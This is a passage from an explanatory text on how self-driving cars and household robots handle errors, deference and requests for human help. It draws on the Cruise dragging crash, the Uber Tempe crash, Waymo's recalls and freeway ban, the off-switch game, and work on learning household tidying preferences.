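Waymo's recalls involved no reported injuries. The worst outcome of a misapplied rule in a commercial robotaxi happened in San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023. A woman was crossing Fifth Street against the light when the driver of a Nissan hit her and fled. The impact threw her in front of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour (30 km/h), ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

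Cruise (2024) released two reports it had commissioned on the crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with the authorities, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes. After a collision, Cruise's software made the car either do an emergency stop or pull over, depending on what the car had hit, on which side and how severely. Getting out of the traffic is sensible after a scrape along the side, but the car should stay where it is after hitting a person head-on.

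Exponent found that the software responded wrongly because it had located the woman wrongly. Just before the impact, the relevant lidar sensors detected only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side collision and made the car pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane and should not have needed to move, but its map misplaced the edge of the lane. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified or tracked them.

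The car stopped only because its left rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the vehicle. Otherwise it might have dragged her as far as 100 feet (30 metres). Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating.

Perception was therefore at fault, but a better rule could have tolerated the error. The software's confusion over whether she was a pedestrian made no difference, because Cruise had programmed it to treat any object that wasn't a vehicle as a person when choosing its response. But the engineers had taken no similar precaution against errors about where the person was. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) argues that the car should not have moved until it was clear where everyone nearby was, including anyone underneath.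 Koopman suspects that Cruise's designers were under pressure to keep its cars from blocking the road, because earlier robotaxis had been heavily criticized for stopping in traffic.

The first impact also involved a prediction error. As the woman crossed its lane, the robotaxi more than doubled its speed because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. It then predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them, but it checked only whether either would get in its own way. According to Exponent, the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her if it had begun to brake when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. A reasonable human driver probably could not have reacted in time. Koopman objects that Exponent switches between standards, excusing the robotaxi at one point because no human could have reacted so fast and at another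 because the software was immature.

### What Cruise told the regulators

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October, but its staff did not mention it in most of those meetings. They meant to let the video "speak for itself", but according to Quinn Emanuel, connection problems probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing it clearly and in full. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours and discussed the dragging openly with San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments. However, it left the dragging out of its written report to NHTSA that day and out of another report ten days after the crash. Journalists saw only a video that did not include the dragging.

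The California DMV said it had learned about the dragging from another agency, and on 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise's leaders had intended to mislead anyone; it blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede or influence its investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The prosecution is deferred, so prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the agreement within three years (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

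The omission also mattered in practice because every Cruise car had the same pull-over routine. The company kept its driverless fleet running for more than three weeks after the crash, until it paused operations on 26 October. A regulator who had known about the dragging from the first day could have asked at once whether the other cars would do the same.

In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covers 950 vehicles, Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, between two and 20 such collisions would be expected over 200 million miles, the distance Waymo's fleet has now driven. Cruise updated the software so that a car in the same situation would stay still. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), Cruise had ceased business by January 2025, and the agency closed its investigation.

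### Waiting to see whether the alarm is false

Five years before Cruise's car moved when it should have stayed still, an Uber test car failed to brake and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road on the night of 18 March 2018, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash second by second in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

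The car was travelling at 44 miles per hour (71 km/h) when its radar first detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its label for her without settling on "pedestrian", and each time it discarded the record of how she had been moving. It therefore kept predicting that she was standing still or travelling along the next lane, and never that she would walk across the road. Uber had not designed the software to account for jaywalkers.

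The software recognised an emergency with 1.2 seconds left. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason, so they had added a rule called "action suppression". For one second the car would hold off braking while the software checked the hazard or the human operator in the driver's seat took over. The car did not warn the operator that this second had begun. She had been looking down and, according to the board, her phone had distracted her throughout the trip.

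After the one-second delay, another rule allowed the car to brake hard only if this could prevent the collision completely. Otherwise, the car would sound an alert and slow down gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h).

The board's figures allow a rough estimate of how these rules affected the speed of the impact. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. If it had immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared, the most that Uber allowed, it would have hit the woman at about 18 miles per hour. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, so it would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach full strength, and the car would have hit her at more than 30 miles per hour. Removing the one-second delay would not have helped much unless Uber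 had also relaxed its other limits.

Uber's converted Volvo had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman moved. Volvo's braking system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three, although Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

Uber had some reason to worry about false alarms. Its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle had rear-ended the test car. The board doesn't say whether needless braking caused any of these collisions. But the harm from a false alarm is usually much smaller than the harm from ignoring a real one. Suppose 99 of every 100 alarms are false, each needless emergency stop has a 1-in-1,000 chance of injuring someone, and braking for a real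 alarm always saves one person. Braking at every alarm would then injure about one person for every ten it saved.

Perception, prediction and weighing all failed in Tempe. The board nevertheless named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety procedures and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. This is partly fair, because an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. But Uber had asked her to watch a machine that almost always works, which people do badly. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's tracking history when the label changed, and braked as hard as allowed even when braking could only soften the impact. Uber also made Volvo's emergency braking available while Uber's own system was driving.

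### When stopping does harm

In all these cases the car should have stopped or stayed still, but that doesn't mean a car in doubt should always stop. Many designs use stopping as their fallback, and engineers call the result a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the industry's definition requires only a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, even if another option would reduce it further.

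Stopping unexpectedly can cause a crash. In August 2024 Cruise recalled 1,194 of its systems because they sometimes braked without good reason when another road user was following closely. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* identifies the danger as a rear-end collision. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) limits the fault to software from before 14 May 2024, when the company restarted supervised driving.

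Even slowing down can be a mistake. Interconnects' *Cruise's collisions and adapting to AI* describes an August 2023 crash in which a Cruise car detected a siren, slowed down, entered a junction on a green light and collided with a fire engine. The article suggests, partly as a guess, that engineers naturally make a car slow down when it is less certain about what is happening. This gives the car more time on an open road, but in a junction it also keeps the car in the fire engine's path for longer.

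A stationary car can also harm people who never come near it. In the same month, a long line of Cruise cars stopped and clogged streets in San Francisco's North Beach, and the city complained repeatedly that robotaxis were obstructing emergency crews. If an ambulance arrives late because a robotaxi has blocked the street, the car's caution harms the patient, and the company's crash statistics don't include that harm.

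Cruise's engineers had recognised that some ways of stopping are better than others, and the company ranked technical faults by severity in five levels. With a minor fault, the car could work until the end of the day. At the second level it could finish its trip under stricter limits, and at the third it pulled over somewhere safe. At the fourth it slowed gradually while steering away from places such as junctions. It stopped quickly in its lane only at the fifth level, when its main driving system had failed completely. This scheme is sensible when the car can detect what is wrong, but a car that has misinterpreted the scene around it may register no fault at all.

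After a collision, whether the car should stay or pull over depends on the chance *u* that someone is trapped under or against it, and the chance *r* that another vehicle will hit it while it is stationary and seriously injure someone. If moving would certainly injure a trapped person just as seriously, the car should pull over only when *u* is smaller than *r*. On a slow city street, *r* might be 1 in 10,000 for a half-minute wait. If the car has just hit something it can't identify, there are no grounds for assuming that *u* is lower than that, so it should stay. On an unlit motorway, *r* might be 1 in 50. If a lorry has scraped the car's side there and nobody is on foot nearby, staying in the lane is more dangerous than pulling over.

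Both values are invented, and real ones would be hard to measure. But the comparison shows a gap in Cruise's rule, which used a single estimate of where the collision had happened and made no allowance for error in it.

### Choosing a repair

Some faults can be fixed without changing a car's priorities. In early 2023 Cruise found that its cars could wrongly predict how articulated vehicles, such as bendy buses, would move. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029*, Cruise finished updating the affected cars on 25 March and had determined that the same situation would not recur. Correcting the predictions was enough because the planner's priorities were already good.

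| Repair | Example | What it changes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the prediction | Cruise and articulated vehicles | The forecast the planner uses | A later release may introduce a new error |
| Re-rank the goals | Waymo and school buses | Which goal wins in a conflict | The winning goal may be wrong in a rare case |
| Add an exception | Cruise after the dragging | The response to one type of situation | The car may not recognise that situation |
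| Restrict where or when the car drives | Waymo and floods | How often the car meets the problem | The car may meet it anyway |
| Stop and wait | Any car in doubt | How long the car has to get more information | The stationary car may be in danger or in the way |

Re-ranking works well when one goal should nearly always win, such as staying still for a school bus, and it doesn't depend on the car correctly predicting what the bus will do. But suppose an ambulance with its siren on comes up behind a Waymo that has stopped for a school bus. If the Waymo stays exactly where it is, the ambulance has to wait, but if the Waymo drives past the bus, it may hit a child. A good human driver would edge over to the kerb without passing the bus. Whichever goal ranks first, the car can do this only if the planner has included it among its candidate paths.

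An exception is more precise, but it tends to cover only the kind of accident that prompted it. Cruise said its fault could occur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path, and that the updated car would have stayed still on 2 October. A regulator can infer little from this about what the car would do if someone were caught against its side or had a coat shut in its door. A broader exception that forbids the car to move after any collision with something that might be a person would cover these cases too, but stopped cars would block lanes more often.

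A restriction is the quickest repair, which is why Waymo could introduce one within hours of the flood. It is also the most honest one when the engineers don't yet know how to correct the behaviour. But some people lose the service when it rains, and restrictions work only for hazards that a company can forecast or map. Waymo can keep its cars off roads that often flood, but a pedestrian might fall in front of a car on almost any road.

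Stopping and waiting is most useful when more information is coming soon. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after it detects a collision, even if it holds up traffic. In San Francisco, Cruise's remote staff were connected to the car's cameras and microphones within five seconds of the impact. One of them saw the woman on the bonnet and could hear the bumps, but the car had already begun to pull over.

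## Deciding whom the vehicle should obey and when it should ask

Cruise's car pulled over without waiting for the remote staff who were watching through its cameras. Other people also direct driverless cars. An officer may wave one through a red light, a road worker may close its lane with cones, and a passenger may want to get out early. Designers have to decide whom the car should obey, and when it should stop and ask someone.

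### Who gives the directions

When someone gives the vehicle an instruction, it has to determine whether that person has the authority to give it, what they meant, and how long the instruction applies. Human drivers usually work out all three without noticing.

| Who | Authority | Meaning | How long it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police officer | Can overrule lights and signs, but a stranger in a similar jacket can't | A raised hand may be for this car or the one beside it | Until the officer releases the car |
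| Road worker | Usually limited to the work site | A stop paddle counts when the worker holds it out, not when it hangs at their side | Until the worker turns the sign or the site ends |
| Remote assistant | Comes from the company, which can't suspend traffic law | A "no" may answer a different question from the one the car needed to settle | Only while the scene stays as the assistant saw it |
| Passenger | Can end the trip, but can't accept risks for other people | "Stop here" rarely means in the middle of a junction | Until the passenger changes their mind |
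| Passer-by | Usually none, though a driver's wave can settle who goes first | A wave may be a greeting | A few seconds |

Scenes that look almost the same can require different behaviour from a car. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares a person resting a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. In the first case, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. In the second, it should wait until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". The roadworks that would explain the worker's presence may be out of sight round a corner. Koopman also wonders how a car would interpret a stop sign printed on a student's T-shirt.

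It can be just as unclear who has authority over the car. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer, or if the police divert it onto a highway where it isn't allowed to drive. In the second case, an officer and a state regulator have given the car conflicting instructions. It can still partly obey both by staying off the closed road and the highway, and stopping at the kerb to ask for help.

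It seems reasonable for a car to stop for almost anyone who tells it to, but to require good evidence of authority before it breaks a traffic rule on someone's instructions. Instructions to stop rarely conflict with one another, and mistakenly obeying one usually does little harm. If a prankster in a yellow jacket holds up a hand, the car loses half a minute, whereas someone may die if the prankster waves it through a red light. However, this policy would let anybody trap a passenger by standing in front of the car, and it fails on a freeway, where stopping is itself dangerous.

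### Closed lanes

Traffic cones are also instructions, even though the person who placed them may no longer be there. Waymo began offering public rides on freeways in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars became aware of closures and responded to them. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction lanes.

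Waymo described these events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed in June and amended in July. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo said the cars had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had not recognised the construction zone. That wording leaves open whether the cars failed to perceive the closure or perceived it and gave it too little weight.

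A planner that weighs risks badly could easily send a robotaxi into a closed lane. The lane is empty, so a planner that mostly counts nearby vehicles may rate it the safest on the freeway. If a lorry drifts towards the robotaxi, escaping through a gap between two cones scores well for the next few seconds. But people may be working on foot further ahead, trusting that no car will come.

At least one passenger was in a car that did something like this. In ABC7 San Francisco's *Trapped in a haywire Waymo* (2026), Elliot Slade says his car went through the cones, sped up, and drew a highway patrol officer into a chase. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, dates what appears to be the same ride to May. Waymo does not mention a chase in its filing, but the repair included a better response to emergency vehicles when a car may be in a construction zone. This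 suggests the earlier software did not respond to them well enough.

The updated software was also meant to recognise construction zones more reliably, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow down when the car might be in one. Waymo enabled its remote assistants to do more to help a car that had already entered a closure. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June every car that could operate without a driver had the new software.

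It did not solve the problem. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. According to Wilkins, Waymo updated the software again on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three cars drove into lanes that road workers had closed with cones.

### The traffic break

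Also on 6 November, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco came up behind the California Highway Patrol, which was running a traffic break. In a traffic break, one or more patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, which opens a gap where crews can remove debris or clear a crash. Hogan, who had never heard of a traffic break before moving to California, was confused by the first one but stayed behind the patrol car, assuming that an officer weaving with lights flashing didn't want to be passed.

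The Waymo tried to get past, and Rivers reports that it briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked that as well. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes video of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

The published accounts don't explain why the car did this. It may not have recognised the patrol cars as police. Or it may have recognised them but still predicted their movements as it would those of any erratic driver, and moving away from an erratic driver is sensible. In that case the error was in interpreting what the officers meant, and better detection of police cars would not be enough to correct it. The car may also have correctly detected that the road ahead was clear, because the purpose of a traffic break is to clear the road.

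California's DMV changed Waymo's permit on 11 November to bar its driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department cited the traffic break and an incident on 5 November, when three Waymos entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department found the incursions had recurred despite earlier corrective action and restrictions. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets, though it continues to test there with a trained specialist in the car. The department has given no date for lifting the ban and first wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

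The department had good reason to stop relying on Waymo's updates. Waymo had changed its software or its operations after each group of incidents, and its cars had still gone on entering closures. Waymo points out that nobody was hurt on Route 101, and that by its own count its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. The ban could conceivably cause injuries, since some passengers who can no longer take a robotaxi on the freeway will presumably go with a human driver instead. But Waymo's figure combines all kinds of road, so it is very weak evidence about the risk to someone repairing a crash barrier behind a line of cones, whose only protection is that drivers obey the cones.

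On 19 November Waymo filed recall 26E086 over the closed lanes. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. Waymo had no permanent remedy yet and kept the cars off freeways in the meantime.

### Losing sight of the officer

Waymo filed another recall on the same day, over junctions where an officer or another emergency worker directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals.

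If that description fits the collision, the car correctly identified the officer's authority and the signal's meaning, but not how long the signal applied. An officer's order still applies when a bus blocks the view of the officer, and a human driver would wait for the bus to pass.

The car needs to remember the order, but not forever, since the officer may have released the traffic or gone home while out of sight. Suppose officers at such junctions hold a line of cars for 40 seconds on average, and that a hold is equally likely to end at any moment. The probability that it has ended after *t* seconds out of sight is 1 − e^(−*t*/40). After 3 seconds this is 7%, so the car should stay. After two minutes it is 95%, but a 5% chance of driving into crossing traffic is far too high. By then the car should be edging forward for a better view or asking a remote assistant.

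Waymo finished sending out its hand-signal update on 6 November, the day of the traffic break. A rule about an officer standing in a junction probably does little to help a car behind a patrol car weaving across a freeway, although both officers mean roughly the same thing.

### The answer from Michigan

Remote assistants advise the car when its software can't handle a situation alone. The best public account of how this can go wrong is the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report on one incident in Austin, Texas.

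At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The weather was clear and the road was dry. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, and up to this point it had behaved correctly. Waymo had told NHTSA a month earlier that all the cars in its school-bus recall had received new software.

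Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The driver behind followed it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none hit anyone.

The investigators have not yet determined a probable cause, and the preliminary account does not explain why the assistant answered wrongly. The question may have contributed, because it combined whether the vehicle was a school bus with whether its signals were active, and a "No" could answer either. The four cars driving past may also have made it look as if the bus had finished loading, since an assistant who joins a scene halfway through can't easily tell whether other drivers are obeying the law.

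Whatever the reason, the car had already made the right choice and gave it up on the strength of one word. A different design would treat the answer as evidence to combine with what the sensors detect. Suppose the car is 90% confident that the signals are active, and assistants answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.32

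or about one in three. No sensible planner would pass a school bus at those odds to save a minute. The car should stay and ask someone else. If another assistant independently answered "No", the probability would fall to about 2%, which might still be too high next to a group of children.

The NTSB gives no figure for the real car's confidence, which may have been much lower than this. If it was 50%, a single "No" would reduce the probability to 5%. But a company that makes the assistant's answer final discards any evidence the car already had.

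### More rare events than anyone can train for

Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, expects companies to need this help for a long time, even as their software improves. The argument starts from edge cases, which Koopman defines as things that are missing from the training data or under-represented in it, though they can be common in the world. A car trained where nobody wears a heavy coat may have trouble with one in winter, and ordinary objects can form a combination the car has never encountered.

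Each kind of edge case may be extremely rare even though edge cases as a whole are not. Suppose there are 100,000 kinds, and a car meets each one once in 10 billion miles on average. The car then meets an edge case every 100,000 miles on average. In 200 million miles, a fleet would meet about 2,000 edge cases, nearly all of different kinds. If engineers perfectly fixed how the cars handle each of these, 98% of the kinds would remain, and the average distance between encounters with unfixed kinds would rise only from 100,000 miles to about 102,000.

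The numbers are invented, and engineers would have a much easier job if there were fewer kinds of situation and each came up more often. Fixing one case may also help with similar ones. Still, the calculation shows why collecting more data can make a car better at handling every situation it has met but hardly change how often it meets a new one. Koopman thinks nobody will solve this problem in the foreseeable future, and that the industry has already admitted this by hiring people to help the cars.

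Robotaxi executives tend to describe these assistants as optional advisers. Koopman objects that they have an essential safety role, and the Austin case supports him. There, the assistant answered a factual question about a bus, and the answer in effect gave the car permission to go.

Koopman argues that for the arrangement to be safe, the car must recognise when it needs help, which is hard because machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The assistant must understand the scene, sometimes including what happened before the call, such as the car passing a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back. The assistant must also have enough time and be able to do something useful. Assistants must make few dangerous mistakes, because the car often has no way to catch them.

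Koopman claims that every robotaxi incident in the news is a failure on one of these points. That is nearly true by definition, since whenever a car does something wrong by itself, one can say that it should have asked. Koopman's use of "edge case" is similarly broad, covering every mistake that doesn't come from faulty equipment. Some faults are easier to understand as bad priorities. For example, more recordings of closed lanes would not help much if the planner's weights still favored a gap in the cones. The list is still useful for finding where the help failed. In Austin the car asked, had time to wait, and got a wrong answer. Waymo's published account of the freeway closures gives no sign that the cars asked before they drove in.

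### What a second opinion is worth

Whether a car should ask depends on how uncertain it is and how good the answer is likely to be. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues at Berkeley analysed a simple version of this choice in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A robot is unsure how much a person would value an action. It can take the action, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide whether to switch it off. If the person always decides correctly, the robot can never expect to do worse by letting them decide.

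Suppose a car has stopped at a barrier that may or may not close the road. The road is open with probability 0.8 and closed with probability 0.2. Driving round the barrier is worth +10 if the road is open and −30 if it is closed, and staying put is worth 0. Driving round without asking is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. If the car first asks someone who always judges correctly, it drives round only when the road is open, so asking is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. Asking is worth 6 more because it avoids the expected loss of 0.2 × 30 = 6 from driving round when the road is closed.

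Real judges make mistakes. If the judge is wrong with probability *e*, whether the road is open or closed, the car gets the +10 only in a share 1 − *e* of the good cases and suffers the −30 in a share *e* of the bad ones. Asking is then worth

8(1 − *e*) − 6*e* = 8 − 14*e*

If the judge is wrong one time in ten, asking is worth 6.6. Asking is better than driving round at once as long as 8 − 14*e* is more than 2, so *e* must be below 3/7, or about 43%. Even a fairly poor judge is therefore worth asking, because the car is so unsure and the penalty for a mistake is so large.

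The threshold falls quickly as the car becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that the road is open, driving round at once is worth 9.6, and a perfect judge raises this only to 9.9. The car should then ask only a judge who is wrong less than 3% of the time. This is reasonable if the confidence is justified, but if the real chance of a closed road is still 20%, the car will pass up a gain of 6 because it has calculated a gain of 0.3. The calculation doesn't protect against misplaced confidence, which Koopman thinks is common in exactly the situations where cars most need help.

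In the original off-switch game, the robot is unsure what the person wants. Waymo's car in Austin was unsure about a fact, but the same calculation applies. The off-switch argument supports deferring to people only to the extent that they are likely to know better. Obeying the police is different, because an officer running a traffic break is entitled to obedience even from a driver who can see further down the road. A car that obeyed only when it calculated that the officer was likely to be right would pass the patrol car whenever it was confident enough.

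### Waiting for an answer

Another assumption of the game is that the answer comes instantly and without penalty. If waiting lowers the payoff by *c*, asking is worth 8 − 14*e* − *c*. With a judge who is wrong one time in ten, asking is worthwhile only while *c* is below 4.6. If each second at the barrier lowers the payoff by 0.1 because the car is blocking a lane, that limit is reached after 46 seconds. Koopman estimates that an assistant may need tens of seconds or longer just to understand a complicated scene, so there is little time to spare even on a quiet street. On a freeway there is none, because a car travelling at 65 miles per hour (105 km/h) covers nearly 900 metres in half a minute and would be well inside a closed lane before anyone answered.

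The waiting time also depends on how many other cars are asking. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars came to a halt at junctions. Waymo explained a few days later that its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm before the car goes. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for confirmation at about the same time that requests backed up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

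An invented example shows how quickly this happens. If 20 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, together they can answer 40 a minute. They can keep up with 30 requests a minute, but at 100 the backlog grows by 60 every minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 15 minutes. At 0.1 per second, the penalty for that wait is 90, nine times the most the car could gain by crossing. The true penalty would be higher, because the delay at one junction spreads to the next and may hold up a fire engine.

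Each request was reasonable on its own. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was much smaller, and a single broken traffic light is a good reason to check. But the design had no way to make cars ask less when help was scarce. Raising the level of doubt at which a car asks would shorten the queue, but cars acting alone would make more mistakes. Waymo instead gave its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This is probably better, because one reliable report about the whole district replaces hundreds of identical questions, although hundreds of cars will act on the report if it is wrong.

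Koopman wants companies to plan for such surges, including those after an earthquake or a hurricane. Keeping extra assistants for a disaster that may never come is expensive, and the business depends on having far fewer assistants than cars. An earthquake could also knock out the phone network, so that assistants couldn't reach the cars at all. The cars would then need a decent way to get out of the road on their own.

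### When the car and the assistant make the same mistake

The threshold of 3/7 depends on the judge being equally likely to err whether the road is open or closed, which may not be true of remote assistants. They see the scene through the car's own cameras, so glare or a parked lorry that hides the closure from the car may hide it from them too. They may also get into the habit of approving, since the car is usually right.

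The clearest example is an assistant who approves everything. In the barrier case, this assistant is wrong only when the road is closed, which is 20% of the time. That error rate is well below 43%, but asking the assistant adds no value.

| Who decides | How often they are wrong | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | never | 8 |
| Judge who errs equally on open and closed roads | 20% | 5.2 |
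| Assistant who misses half the closed roads and no open ones | 10% | 5 |
| Assistant who approves everything | 20% | 2 |

With the last assistant, the car gets 2 whether it asks or drives round at once, so any delay makes asking worse. A company should measure how often its assistants refuse when they ought to, for example by mixing in recorded scenes where the right answer is known to be "stop". If it measured only how often they were right, it would rate this assistant at 80% and might be satisfied.

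A company can make the same mistake when it adds a second assistant. The earlier calculation, in which two "No" answers reduced the risk at the school bus to 2%, holds only if the two people err independently. If both see the same four cars driving past and draw the same conclusion, the second answer adds almost no information, and the probability that the signals are active stays near one in three.

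More useful evidence would come from a source that fails for different reasons. A school bus could send a radio signal whenever its stop arm is out, and a highway patrol could notify the company before it starts a traffic break. These channels could also fail, for example if a transmitter broke or an officer was too busy to call, but they wouldn't be affected by glare on a Waymo's camera or a line of impatient drivers on East Oltorf Street.

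## Learning what a household wants from its robot

A home has no stop arms, traffic cones or highway patrol to show a robot the rules. Collin and Ayub (2026) point out in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* that nobody writes down a household's rules, which develop over time and often defy common sense. One person keeps belongings in view because they forget anything they can't see. Another displays the things they love and hides the rest. A robot that tidied the first person's flat by the second person's rules might leave an old photograph on the table but put the pills in a cupboard, where the first person would forget them.

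People also have preferences about how a robot moves and handles things. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a set of tests for robot arms, lists 37 of them. Some users want the arm to slow down, keep away from the wine bottle or pick things up by the handle. Others want it to throw an object instead of placing it, or to serve double portions. Few people would think to mention the wine bottle until the robot knocked it over, just as the owners in Russell's example would not have thought to mention the cat. People who share a home also often want different things.

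In some ways a home robot has an easier job than a self-driving car. It serves the same few people every day, and most of its mistakes are easy to undo. Someone can move a jumper out of the wrong drawer in a few seconds, so the robot can learn partly by making mistakes, except when a mistake could break something, such as a vase.

### Generalising from a few examples

The simplest way to teach a robot where things go is to tell it, but doing this for every object is tedious. *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) asks the user for only a few examples and has a large language model turn them into a rule. Suppose a user says that a yellow shirt and white socks go in the drawer, while a dark purple shirt and a black shirt go in the closet. The model summarises this as light-coloured clothes in the drawer and dark ones in the closet. The robot then photographs each object on the floor,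 sorts it into one of the two categories and puts it away.

The four examples also fit another rule, that dark shirts go in the closet and everything else goes in the drawer. Black socks would go in a different place under each rule, and only the user knows which is right. Because TidyBot's rules are ordinary sentences, the user could at least read them and correct a wrong one.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on 96 written scenarios, each with two to five places to put things. They measured how often the model chose the right place for objects that were not among the examples.

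| What the language model had to go on | Right place |
|---|---|
| Common sense alone | 45.6% |
| The user's examples, without a summary | 78.5% |
| The examples and its own summary | 91.2% |
| A summary written by a person | 97.5% |

The model's choices were usually sensible, but wrong for the particular user more than half the time. *When to Personalize Household Object Search* (2026) describes the same problem when a robot has to find a mug or a set of keys. A language model's guesses about where people leave such things differ from where residents leave them, which can make the search worse.

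The researchers also built the robot, an arm on a wheeled base, and had it clear 10 objects from the floor in each of eight scenarios, running each scenario three times. It put 85% of the objects in the right place. Its cameras located 92.5% of the objects, its classifier correctly identified 95.5% of those, and the arm succeeded with 96.2% of the ones correctly identified. The language model never chose the wrong place for an object the cameras had located, so these three rates multiply to the overall 85%. But the room made the task easier than usual, because two cameras looked down from overhead and the researchers had entered the position of every container by hand.

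The users in the written scenarios were also unusually helpful, since each followed a clear rule. For *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) paid 72 online workers to arrange household objects in pictured fridges, pantries, cabinets, dressers and shelves, six times each. When they compared some of the fridges with ones arranged by rule, they found that people were less consistent from one time to the next and differed more from each other. One user, for example, put the peanut butter on various shelves but preferred it next to the bread.

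On this test, called PARSEC, a version of TidyBot matched the user's own placement for 44% of objects. The fall from 91% exaggerates how much harder it is to learn real people's preferences, because this version was given only one of each user's earlier arrangements and the furniture was different. Ramachandruni and Chernova's own method reached 59%. It used all five earlier arrangements and the objects already on the shelves, and it allowed an object to have several acceptable places.

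An exact match is a strict standard, since many people don't mind which of two identical shelves holds the mugs. The researchers asked 108 other people to judge the arrangements. For furniture with different kinds of surface, these raters called the best method's arrangement a perfect match for the user's preferences in 61% of responses. They tolerated most differences, but objected when the robot put irrelevant things in the vegetable drawer or on the easiest shelf to reach. The user might have been fussier, though, since the raters were strangers inferring what the user wanted.

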